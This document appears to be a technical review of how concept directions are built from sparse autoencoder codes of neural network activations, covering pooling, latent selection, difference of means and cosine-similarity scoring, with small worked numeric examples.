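# Linear concept directions in sparse autoencoder feature spaces and their use for classification

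## Activations, sparse autoencoders and concepts

A concept direction is a vector that represents a property of a neural network's inputs, such as "this comment is toxic" or "this photo shows stripes". One way to build this vector is with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that converts the internal state of a larger network into a long list of numbers, most of them zero. An analyst runs the SAE on inputs that have the property and averages the resulting lists to get the direction. To test a new input, the analyst runs the same SAE on it and computes the cosine similarity between its list and the direction. A high similarity is evidence that the input has the property.

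The method comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what neural networks compute. The method needs labels only for the averaging step, since the SAE learns from unlabelled data. People can look up what the large entries of the average respond to. The method assumes that networks encode concepts as directions that add together (the linear representation hypothesis) and that the SAE can express those concepts with few non-zero numbers.

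### Activations and superposition

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of the input. In a language model the pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In an image model they are patches of the image or the whole image. The activation is written $x$ and has $n$ entries. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides a public collection of SAEs for language models in which $n$ ranges from 2,048 to 5,120. SAEs for language models commonly take the residual stream as input, which is the running vector to which every layer adds its output.

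In layers where each entry of an activation belongs to a neuron, single entries can sometimes be interpreted on their own. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) cites neurons in an image model that respond cleanly to curves. This seldom works in language models. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) gives the example of a single neuron that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In the residual stream, there is no reason to expect single entries to be meaningful, because one could apply an invertible linear map to the whole vector, undo the map in the weights that read it, and have the same model with different entries.

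The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. In $n$ dimensions only $n$ directions can be mutually perpendicular, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a tiny network with five synthetic features and two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

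Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with value 1 adds cos 72° ≈ 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour, even when the neighbour is absent. This interference is infrequent when features are rarely active, so sparsity makes the overlap worthwhile.

It is less certain how much of this carries over to large networks. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what to generalize from their toy models, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, still lists open empirical questions about trained networks. The review also gives a theoretical reason to read activations with a nonlinear method. A linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a layer whose width grows almost as fast as the square of the number of features, while methods that search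 for a sparse solution can succeed with a width that grows only linearly. An SAE approximates such a search with a learned function that takes little compute.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns the activation $x$ into the sparse code $z$, and a decoder, which turns $z$ back into an estimate $\hat{x}$ of the activation:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

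Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. The code has $M$ entries, with $M$ much larger than $n$, and each entry is a latent. Written out, the decoder is a weighted sum,

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$, the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the decoder direction of latent $i$. If latents 12 and 907 have the values 3 and 1 and all others are zero, the rebuilt activation is $b_{\text{dec}} + 3d_{12} + d_{907}$.

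The training loss adds a reconstruction error to a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z).$$

The training loss uses no labels. The constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. Shu and colleagues explain that with no sparsity penalty, the SAE could reconstruct its inputs without separating out individual features. Too large a penalty makes it discard information needed for reconstruction.

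SAE designs differ mainly in $\sigma$ and in how they enforce sparsity. Early SAEs for language models used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, together with the L1 penalty $S(z) = \lVert z \rVert_1$, the sum of the latents' values. This penalty depends on how large each latent is, not only on whether it is active, so it pulls every active latent toward zero, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) points out. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that lengthening the decoder directions and shrinking the latents to match also lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Designers prevent this by holding every decoder direction at length 1.

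Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty and used TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the rest. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, leaves values above it unchanged and sets all others to zero. Its loss counts the non-zero latents, $S(z) = \lVert z \rVert_0$. Because this count changes in jumps, training the thresholds relies on approximate gradients.

Two made-up inputs to an SAE with four latents show the difference:

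| Values before $\sigma$ | ReLU | TopK, $k=2$ | JumpReLU, all thresholds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 0.4, −1.2, 0.9 | 3.0, 0.4, 0, 0.9 | 3.0, 0, 0, 0.9 | 3.0, 0, 0, 0.9 |
| 3.0, 2.0, 1.5, 0.9 | 3.0, 2.0, 1.5, 0.9 | 3.0, 2.0, 0, 0 | 3.0, 2.0, 1.5, 0.9 |

TopK keeps the same number of latents active for every input, however complex the input is, while JumpReLU lets the number vary. This choice affects averages of the codes because it determines which of the smaller values are included.

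The L0 of an SAE is the average number of non-zero latents per input. The Qwen Team released TopK SAEs with an L0 of 50 or 100 and between 32K and 128K latents, which is 16 or 64 times the length of the activation. In the sparsest of them, which has 80K latents and an L0 of 50, about one entry in 1,600 is non-zero. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's SAEs for its Gemma 3 models. These use JumpReLU, with widths from 16k to about a million latents and target L0 values from 10 to 150. To reach a target $L_0^\star$, training penalizes the squared gap $(\lVert z \rVert_0 - L_0^\star)^2$ instead of the number of non-zero latents. The L0 on a release's label is only approximate for other text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, on Wikipedia articles, an older Gemma SAE labeled 70 averaged 76.1 active latents and one labeled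 82 averaged 81.5. Gao and colleagues trained a much wider SAE, with 16 million latents, on activations from GPT-4.

### Latents, decoder directions and concepts

The literature uses the word "feature" for three different objects. A latent, $z_i$, is a number that varies with the input. A decoder direction, $d_i$, is a vector with as many entries as the activation. It is the same for every input and determines how the reconstructed activation changes as the latent grows. A concept is a property that people can label as present or absent, and the label exists before anyone looks inside the network. McDougall and colleagues avoid "feature" for what an SAE learns and reserve it for the hypothetical units that make up the language model's own representations. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) define a feature as any numerical value in a representation and a concept as a quality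 that can be described in words. They call a feature interpretable when its values track a single concept. Nothing in the training loss ensures that a latent will track a single concept.

First letters make a good test case because the labels are unambiguous. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that detect the first letter of a token in the language model Gemma-2-2B. In one SAE, latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S and reaches an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of firings that are correct, and recall, the share of S-tokens on which the latent fires; 1 is perfect.) In another SAE, the concept "starts with L" is split between two latents, 7112 for the lowercase letter and 7657 for the capital. In the first SAE, latent 6510 does not fire on the token "short", although the model can spell that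 word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead, and its decoder direction carries some of the "starts with S" information.

Broader concepts may have no latent at all. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) maps human concepts onto a hierarchy derived from an SAE. In 96% of pairs where one concept contains the other, the broader concept had no place of its own in the hierarchy under exact matching. Common objects, by contrast, can have many latents. In *SPARC* (2025), the label "person" attaches to over 500 latents and "car" to nearly 300, an excess the paper attributes mainly to the procedure for assigning labels.

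Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared single latents with small groups of latents as matches for attributes that people had annotated in images. For each attribute, they chose the single latent with the best F1, and they built the group by adding at each step the latent that best covered the positive images still missing. Groups consistently matched the annotations better than single latents did. Averaging the whole code avoids the need to select latents, because the mean includes every latent that takes part in a concept, but it also includes every latent for anything else the examples happen to share.

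### Probes, held-out data and AUROC

A probe is a classifier that predicts a label from a network's internal values. Inputs with the concept are positive examples, and those without it are negative. A dense probe uses the activation $x$ and is usually a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each entry and converts the weighted sum into a probability. A sparse probe uses the code $z$, often only a handful of its latents. For each of 61 labelled tasks, Gao and colleagues fitted a separate logistic probe to every latent, using its values before the TopK cut, and kept the best probe. Chanin and colleagues increased the number of latents from 1 to 15 and measured the split in "starts with L" by the sharp rise in F1 from one latent to two. The mean-code method is also a sparse probe, but it uses all latents and takes an average instead of fitting weights.

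A probe with thousands of weights can fit accidents of its training examples, so its accuracy on those examples proves little. Picking the best of many thousands of latents carries the same risk. Researchers therefore test the probe only on labelled data kept out of training, called held-out data. Chanin and colleagues, for example, trained on 80% of their tokens and evaluated on the other 20%. A random split exposes chance fits but not a coincidence that runs through the whole dataset, such as toxic comments that all come from one website, because the held-out data contains the same coincidence.

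Most probes output a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the score means "yes". The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank inputs, with no threshold involved. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-).$$

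Suppose three positives score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.5 and 0.1. Five of the six positive–negative pairs are in the right order (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average. AUROC does not depend on how common the concept is, which makes it convenient for comparing tasks, but it can also mislead. If one input in a thousand is positive, a probe with a high AUROC may still flag many more negatives than positives.

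### Earlier concept vectors

Both the averaging and the cosine comparison predate their use with SAEs. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced concept activation vectors for image classifiers. An analyst gathers pictures of a concept, such as striped objects, along with random pictures, trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer, and takes the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Some of the experiments used only 30 pictures. Kim and colleagues mainly wanted to measure how strongly a class such as "zebra" depends on a concept such as "striped", but they also sorted new pictures by cosine similarity to a concept's vector. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest. Because even a random set of pictures yields some vector, they repeated the training,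 typically 500 times, and discarded concepts with inconsistent scores.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used a difference of means instead of a trained classifier. They ran LLaMA-2 language models on simple true and false statements, averaged the dense activations of each group, and took $\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$ as the direction and $\theta^\top x$ as the score. They argue that if another feature varies in the data and its direction overlaps with that of truth, logistic regression tilts its own direction away from truth to cancel the interference. The difference of means still points along truth as long as the other feature varies independently of it. In their experiments, it classified about as accurately as logistic regression, and interventions along it had more effect on whether the model treated a statement as true. Later work has kept it as a standard probe. *Probing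 the Geometry of Truth* (2025), for example, uses it alongside logistic regression and a support vector machine.

Directions built from labels can differ from those an SAE learns. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) compares concept activation vectors with SAE features in an image model and finds relatively small cosine similarities between them. The same subtraction also works on sparse codes, and the Qwen Team describe it as a common way to find latents for steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a direction to its activations. This method averages each latent over the positive examples and over the negative examples, subtracts one average from the other, and keeps the few latents with the largest differences. A concept direction in the SAE's space includes the differences for all the latents.

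## Averaging sparse codes into a concept direction

To build a concept direction, an analyst needs a trained SAE, some positive examples of the concept and, usually, some negative ones. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a layer of the network for which an SAE exists.
2. Run each example through the network and encode the activation of every token or patch at that layer.
3. Pool the codes of each example into a single code $z$.
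4. Average the codes of the $N^+$ positive examples, $\mu^+ = \frac{1}{N^+}\sum_{j=1}^{N^+} z^{(j)}$.
5. Optionally, average the negative examples in the same way to get $\mu^-$, and take $\mu^+ - \mu^-$ as the direction.

An SAE is trained on the activations of one layer in one model, so the available SAEs limit which layers can be used. The model can differ somewhat from the one the SAE was trained on. Bayat, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Large Language Model Activations in Sparse Spaces*, applied SAEs trained on the base versions of Gemma 2 to the instruction-tuned versions and found that they transferred well. The text can come from any source. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, passed movie descriptions and other chatbots' answers through Llama 3.3 70B and encoded its activations at layer 50.

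This worked example uses an SAE with four latents, which respond to clinical terms, hospitals, formal English and sport. The concept is "medical text", with three medical texts as positives and two sports reports as negatives.

| | Clinical terms | Hospitals | Formal English | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Positive 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Positive 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
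| Negative 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Negative 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| $\mu^+$ | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| $\mu^-$ | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| $\mu^+ - \mu^-$ | 2 | 2 | 0 | −3 |

The largest entry of $\mu^+$ is for the formal English latent, which is unrelated to medicine. Subtracting $\mu^-$ removes this entry only because the sports reports are equally formal. If the negatives were informal messages about sport, with a value of 0 for this latent, the entry would stay at 3 and the direction would partly represent formality. The subtraction also gives the sport latent a value of −3, the largest entry in absolute value, although none of the medical texts activates it. The direction separates medical text from sports reports, but it may be worse at separating medical text from text about cookery.

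The mean sparse code for a class can include features of the background as well as the object. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) average SAE codes over all the images of a class to find out what the class contains. About 75% of the ImageNet images labelled as leatherback sea turtles show a beach, and only 15% were taken underwater, so the mean code for "sea turtle" gives weight to beach latents along with latents for shells and heads. To separate object latents from context latents, Choi and Lim mask the image region that a latent responds to and measure how far the image's match with the class name drops. They also measure how well that region alone matches the class name. They classify latents that do poorly on these tests as context, and context latents with an unusually high mean as biases of the dataset.

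Some methods subtract the mean of all the examples instead of the mean of the negatives. One of them is FastCAV, which Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SwordBench*, include in a benchmark of concept vectors for image models. If a fraction $\pi$ of the examples is positive, the overall mean is $\pi\mu^+ + (1-\pi)\mu^-$, and therefore

$$\mu^+ - \mu_{\text{all}} = (1-\pi)(\mu^+ - \mu^-).$$

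The result is shorter than the difference of means but points the same way. In the worked example, $\pi$ is 3/5 and the overall mean is (1.2, 1.2, 3, 1.2). Subtracting this mean from $\mu^+$ leaves (0.8, 0.8, 0, −1.2), which is 0.4 times (2, 2, 0, −3). PatCAV, also in the benchmark, divides the covariance between each entry and the label by the variance of the label. With labels of 0 and 1, this quotient equals the difference of means, so all three methods give the same direction.

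### Pooling tokens or patches

A text of 200 tokens has 200 codes, and step 3 must turn them into one. The common choices are to take the code of the last token, or the mean, the maximum or the sum of each latent over all tokens. Here are three latents on a text of four tokens:

| Values on the four tokens | Last token | Mean | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 6, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 6 | 6 |
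| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 0, 0, 0, 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 3 | 3 |

In a language model that processes text from left to right, the last token's activation depends on every token before it. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) therefore uses that activation as a summary of the text. This last-token pooling misses a latent that fires only in the middle of the text, like the one in the first row. It suits prompts whose final token matters most. Bayat and colleagues, for example, use two-option questions and append the letter of one option, so the last token is the answer.

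Mean pooling weights every token equally, so it dilutes a signal that appears on only a few of them. The value of 6 in the first row shrinks to 1.5 when averaged over four tokens, and would shrink to 0.03 over 200. Choi and Lim average over image patches, which dilutes the signal from small objects in the same way.

Maximum pooling preserves brief signals but discards how many tokens carried them. It is also sensitive to outliers, and it depends on text length because a longer text gives each latent more chances to fire. A latent that fires by accident on one token in a thousand, independently of other tokens, will be non-zero after pooling in about 5% of 50-token texts and 39% of 500-token texts. If the positive examples are longer than the negative ones, many latents will look related to the concept when they are related only to length.

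The sum is the mean times the number of tokens. This factor does not change the cosine similarity between a text and a fixed direction, but it does change the direction itself, because long texts contribute more to $\mu^+$ than short ones. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) keeps only the $N$ largest latents of each token before summing. This removes weak background latents, including those that are weak on every token but would add up over a long text.

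The best pooling method varies by task. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* compared methods on three text-classification tasks, using dense activations rather than SAE codes, and found last-token pooling best on one task and maximum pooling best on the other two. Some image models compress the whole image into one vector, which removes the need to choose a pooling method. Zaigrajew and colleagues chose to work with such vectors partly for this reason.

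### Frequency times magnitude

Each entry of a mean code is the product of two quantities. Let $p_i$ be the fraction of positive examples on which latent $i$ is non-zero, and let $m_i$ be its average value on those examples alone. The examples on which the latent is zero add nothing to the sum, so

$$\mu_i^+ = \frac{1}{N^+}\sum_{j=1}^{N^+} z_i^{(j)} = \frac{(p_i N^+)\, m_i}{N^+} = p_i\, m_i.$$

The latent for hospitals fires on two of the three medical texts, with a mean value of 3 on those two, so its mean over all three is 2/3 × 3 = 2. Choi and Lim therefore interpret a high mean as a sign that a latent appears "frequently and confidently" in a class.

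The mean alone does not show whether a latent fires often or strongly. A latent that is 0.5 on every positive example has a mean of 0.5, and so does one that is 10 on one example in twenty and 0 on the rest. The first might be part of the concept itself, while the second might belong to a subtype or to a few odd examples, and it cannot help to recognise the other 95%. Latents with the same $p$ and $m$ can also behave differently. In the worked example, clinical terms and hospitals both have $p = 2/3$ and $m = 3$, but they fire on different texts, and one varies between 2 and 4 when it fires while the other is always 3.

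Some methods use only how often each latent fires. Jiang and colleagues take each latent's maximum activation over a document, record only whether it fired, and subtract the fraction of documents in which it fired in one dataset from the fraction in another. They tested this on movie descriptions sorted by genre and on answers written in different tones. GPT-5 then rated how closely the top five latents matched the known difference, giving 1 for the same, 0.5 for related and 0 for unrelated. The average was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones, so frequency alone carries much of the information, at least for broad differences like these.

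Counting predates SAE-based methods. *Fast Concept Mapping* (2021) describes a procedure for another kind of network encoding, using five labelled images of a "level door" as its example. The procedure counts how many of the images contain each connection in the encoding and keeps the ten most frequent connections. Each of these connections found in a new image adds evidence for the concept. Some of the labelled images can contain other objects, because a connection that occurs in only one or two of them ranks low.

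A mean code is much less sparse than the individual codes. Latent values are never negative in the usual designs, so they can't cancel, and an entry of $\mu^+$ is non-zero if the latent fired on even one positive example. If each of 100 examples has 50 active latents, the mean code has between 50 and 5,000 non-zero entries. A latent that fires on 1% of positive examples has a 63% chance of appearing in the mean of 100 of them. Its entry will usually be small, since a single firing with value $v$ adds only $v/100$, but there may be thousands of such entries.

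### What averaging does in each space

We can average activations before encoding them or average their codes afterward, and we can decode a direction in code space into activation space. Averaging commutes with decoding, because the decoder is linear apart from the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$, but generally not with encoding, which is nonlinear.

Take the decoder first. Write $e = x - \hat{x}$ for the part of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Every example then satisfies

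$$x = b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{dec}}\,z + e.$$

Averaging this equation over the positives and over the negatives gives two equations with the same $b_{\text{dec}}$. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging leaves

$$W_{\text{dec}}(\mu^+ - \mu^-) = (\bar{x}^+ - \bar{x}^-) - (\bar{e}^+ - \bar{e}^-),$$

where a bar marks an average over the group. The decoded difference of mean codes is therefore the dense difference of means minus the difference in mean reconstruction error.

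Zaigrajew and colleagues call this vector SAE-DiffMean. They average each group's codes, subtract one mean from the other, and multiply the result by $W_{\text{dec}}$. If the SAE's errors have the same average in both groups, SAE-DiffMean is identical to the ordinary difference of means. If no latents respond to the concept at all, the mean codes are equal, the decoded difference is zero, and the dense difference comes entirely from the error terms. So to get anything from the SAE other than a lossy copy of the dense direction, an analyst has to compare the inputs in code space or change the codes before decoding them.

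The identity holds for last-token codes, and for mean pooling if $x$ is the mean activation of the example. Sum pooling adds an extra term equal to $b_{\text{dec}}$ times the difference in average example length between the two groups. The identity fails for max pooling because the largest values of different latents can come from different tokens, so the pooled code may not match any activation the network produced.

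The encoder behaves differently because $\sigma$ sets values to zero. Suppose that, before $\sigma$, a latent has the value 3 on one positive example and −5 on three others. With ReLU its codes are 3, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.75. Averaging the activations first gives the latent a value of −3 before $\sigma$, so its code is 0 even though it fires on a quarter of the examples. Because ReLU is convex, no entry of the mean code is ever smaller than the corresponding entry of the code of the mean. With JumpReLU, an entry of the mean code can be larger or smaller. If the threshold is 2, the values 0 and 3 have a mean code of 1.5, but their average is also 1.5, which is below the threshold and becomes 0. The values 1 and 5 have a mean code of 2.5, which is smaller than the code of their average, 3.

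For this reason the procedure encodes every example separately and averages afterwards. Bayat and colleagues give two reasons why encoding a difference of means already computed from dense activations works badly. First, the SAE learned to encode activations, and a difference between two activations is an unfamiliar kind of input. Most of what the activations share is gone, but the encoder still adds a bias fitted to whole activations. Second, the codes cannot go below zero, so they cannot show that a latent is more active on the negative examples. The −3 for sport in the worked example arises only from subtracting one code from another, so no encoder of this kind could output it. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) describes an earlier attempt with GPT-2 XL in which some of the latents looked relevant to the behaviour and others did not.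 Removing the ones that seemed irrelevant sometimes improved steering.

### Selecting and rescaling latents

Researchers have developed several ways to clean up a raw difference of mean codes, mostly for steering.

One is to use matched pairs. In *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from pairs of prompts that differ in the concept and otherwise match. They encode the last token of each prompt with a Gemma Scope SAE for the model Gemma-2-2B-it and average the codes on each side. The averages define two sets of latents:

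$$I^+ = \{i : \mu_i^+ \neq 0,\ \mu_i^- = 0\}, \qquad I^- = \{i : \mu_i^+ = 0,\ \mu_i^- \neq 0\}.$$

Steering changes only the latents in these sets, and the mean code determines by how much. Matching examples in pairs makes the two sides share topic, length and style, so latents for these properties are active on both sides and cancel in the difference. The arithmetic is the same as without matching, because the average of the differences within pairs equals the difference of the averages.

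Because latents are never negative, a mean of zero implies that the latent was zero on every prompt on that side. A latent in $I^+$ is therefore never more active on the negative prompt of a pair than on the positive one. This consistency requirement is strict and fragile. In the worked example, whose texts are not paired, $I^+$ would contain the latents for clinical terms and hospitals, and $I^-$ would contain the latent for sport. If one sports report mentioned an injured player in hospital and the hospital latent fired at 0.1, that latent would be excluded from both sets. However, a latent that fires on a single positive prompt and no negative ones stays in $I^+$.

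Bayat and colleagues filter out such one-off latents by requiring each latent to fire on at least a fraction $\tau$ of the prompts on its side. They average only its non-zero values, which gives $m_i$ instead of $p_i m_i$. They then set to zero any latent that passes the threshold on both sides, even if its value is ten times as high on one of them, and subtract one side's averages from the other's. The threshold also removes latents for the answer letters in their prompts if the desired answer is A about half the time, because a latent for "A" then fires on about half of the prompts on each side and fails a threshold of 0.7. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, $\tau = 0.7$ shifted the model's behaviour more than the stricter $\tau = 0.9$.

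Other methods retain all latents but change their scale. This matters because a latent with generally large values can dominate a mean difference even if it separates the groups poorly. *CorrSteer* (2025) ranks latents by their correlation with the outcome of a task. For labels of 0 and 1, the correlation is the difference of means divided by the latent's standard deviation $s_i$ over all examples, apart from a constant:

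$$r_i = \sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}\;\frac{\mu_i^+ - \mu_i^-}{s_i}.$$

Zaigrajew and colleagues adapt AurA, which treats each latent as a classifier and computes its AUROC. Each latent's weight is $2(\text{AUROC} - 0.5)$, or zero if the AUROC is 0.5 or less. They also try the difference of medians, which is robust to outliers. On sparse codes, this discards many latents, because any latent that fires on fewer than half of the examples has a median of zero.

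Applied to the worked example, these rules produce quite different vectors:

| Rule | Clinical terms | Hospitals | Formal English | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of mean codes | 2 | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| Difference of frequencies | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | −1 |
| Difference of medians | 2 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Correlation with the label | 0.61 | 0.67 | undefined | −0.92 |
| AUROC weight | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
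| Bayat and colleagues, $\tau = 0.6$ | 3 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Bayat and colleagues, $\tau = 0.7$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

Correlation gives the hospitals latent more weight than the clinical-terms latent because the hospitals latent's values vary less. It is undefined for the formal-English latent, whose values never vary. The AUROC weighting gives the sport latent no weight because it cannot count a latent as evidence against the concept. Raising $\tau$ from 0.6 to 0.7 removes both medical latents, since each fires on only two out of three texts, and leaves a direction that represents the absence of sport. A frequency threshold is most likely to lose concepts that are spread over several latents, each of which fires on only some of the examples.

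The simplest refinement is to rank the latents by some score and keep the top $k$, as the Qwen Team do with mean differences. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested this by steering Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B on three tasks, including sentiment and detoxification. They ranked latents by difference in mean, difference in frequency, both together, and mutual information with the model's behaviour. Under every ranking, as $k$ grew from 100 to 1,500, the success rate rose quickly at first and then levelled off or fell. Most of the useful latents are therefore near the top, and adding many lower-ranked ones can reduce the success rate.

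The ranking is less reliable near the top. With $k$ fixed at 100, Liu and colleagues kept the top 50 latents and drew the other 50 at random from those ranked between 50 and 150. They drew 32 such sets, and some steered better than the original top 100. Some would do so by chance even if the latents ranked between 50 and 150 were all equally good, so the experiment does not identify a better set. It does show that a slightly higher rank is a weak reason to prefer one latent to another.

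Liu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar latents, such as separate latents for lowercase and capital L, some of which may rank high and others low. They therefore select fewer latents by rank alone and fill the remaining places with latents whose decoder directions are close to those already chosen. They multiply each added latent's weight by its highest cosine similarity to an already chosen latent. With latents ranked by mean difference, this raised the steering success rate on sentiment from 59.7% to 62.7% in Llama-2-7B and from 46.9% to 47.5% in Gemma-2-2B. These gains are modest, and a selection rule that helps steering may not help classification, because a latent that fires reliably when a concept is present need not change the model's output much when its activation is increased.

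## Scoring new inputs by cosine similarity

The score of a new input is the cosine of the angle between its code $z$, pooled in the same way as for the labelled examples, and the concept direction $v$, which is either $\mu^+$ or $\mu^+ - \mu^-$:

$$\cos(z, v) = \frac{z \cdot v}{\lVert z \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert} = \frac{\sum_i z_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i z_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}.$$

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Latents are never negative, so the cosine between a code and $\mu^+$ lies between 0 and 1, but the cosine between a code and $\mu^+ - \mu^-$ can be negative.

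### Decision rules

The simplest rule answers "yes" when $\cos(z, v)$ is at least some threshold $t$. In the worked example, $\mu^+$ is (2, 2, 3, 0), with entries for clinical terms, hospitals, formal English and sport. Suppose a new medical text has the code (3, 0, 3, 0) and a new sports report has the code (0, 0, 3, 1). Their cosines with $\mu^+$ are

$$\frac{3\cdot 2 + 3\cdot 3}{\sqrt{18}\,\sqrt{17}} \approx 0.86 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{3 \cdot 3}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{17}} \approx 0.69.$$

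Using the difference of mean codes, (2, 2, 0, −3), as the direction gives scores of 0.34 and −0.23. Both directions rank the medical text higher, but the gap between the scores is much wider with the difference direction.

Another rule compares the input with each class mean and subtracts one cosine from the other. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, use it on dense activations to detect spam and dishonesty. Applied to codes, the score is

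$$\cos(z, \mu^+) - \cos(z, \mu^-) = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert} \cdot \left(\frac{\mu^+}{\lVert \mu^+ \rVert} - \frac{\mu^-}{\lVert \mu^- \rVert}\right).$$

This rule also uses a single direction, as the right-hand side shows, but it scales each mean to length 1 before subtracting. In the worked example the two means have almost the same length, so the scores barely change, to 0.36 for the medical text and −0.20 for the sports report. The scaling matters when one group has much larger codes. If every medical code were ten times as large, the plain difference would be (20, 20, 27, −3), and formal English would again be its largest entry.

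With more than two classes, the analyst computes a mean code $\mu_c$ for each class $c$ and assigns the input to the class whose mean has the highest cosine similarity with $z$. This rule needs no threshold, but it assigns a class even to inputs that belong to none of them.

All three rules assume that inputs with the same property have codes at small angles to each other, which the usual SAE training loss does not require. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) provides some evidence that this happens anyway. It describes SAEs of four designs trained on activations from the image model DINOv2, using ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart. With all four designs, codes from different classes were largely uncorrelated. A training loss can also encourage these small angles directly. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) describes a medical search system that ranks documents by the cosine between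 their codes and the query's code. Its training loss has an extra term that uses relevance labels to raise the cosine between a query and its relevant documents.

### Latents that every input shares

The sports report scores 0.69 against $\mu^+$ although it contains nothing medical. The cosine is a sum with one term for each latent, $z_i v_i / (\lVert z \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$, so the terms show how much each latent contributes. Formal English accounts for all of the sports report's score and 60% of the medical text's. An informal medical text with the code (3, 0, 0, 0) would score 0.49, lower than the sports report, so no threshold on the cosine with $\mu^+$ could classify all three texts correctly.

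This problem is general because the codes are non-negative, so every latent that is active in both the input and the mean adds to the sum and raises the cosine. Latents for punctuation, formal style or the start of a sentence are active in almost any text, so they raise all the scores. Subtracting $\mu^-$ from the direction removes these terms, as it did for formal English.

A shared latent can still affect the score after this subtraction, because it makes $z$ longer. The formal and informal medical texts have the same dot product with the difference, 6, but their cosines are 0.34 and 0.49. The analyst can reduce this effect by subtracting a background mean $m$ from the input as well:

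$$\cos(z - m,\; \mu^+ - m).$$

The background can be the mean of all the labelled examples or of a large unlabelled sample. Subtracting the overall mean of the worked example, (1.2, 1.2, 3, 1.2), gives a score of 0.47 for the medical text and −0.60 for the sports report.

Down-weighting common latents achieves something similar without negative examples. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, borrow inverse document frequency from text search. They multiply latent $i$ by

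$$\text{idf}_i = \max\left(0,\; \log\frac{N}{1 + \text{df}_i}\right),$$

where $N$ is the size of a reference collection and $\text{df}_i$ is the number of items in it on which the latent fires. A latent that fires on every item gets a weight of zero. With the five labelled texts of the worked example as the collection, formal English has a weight of zero and the other three latents each have a weight of log(5/3) ≈ 0.51.

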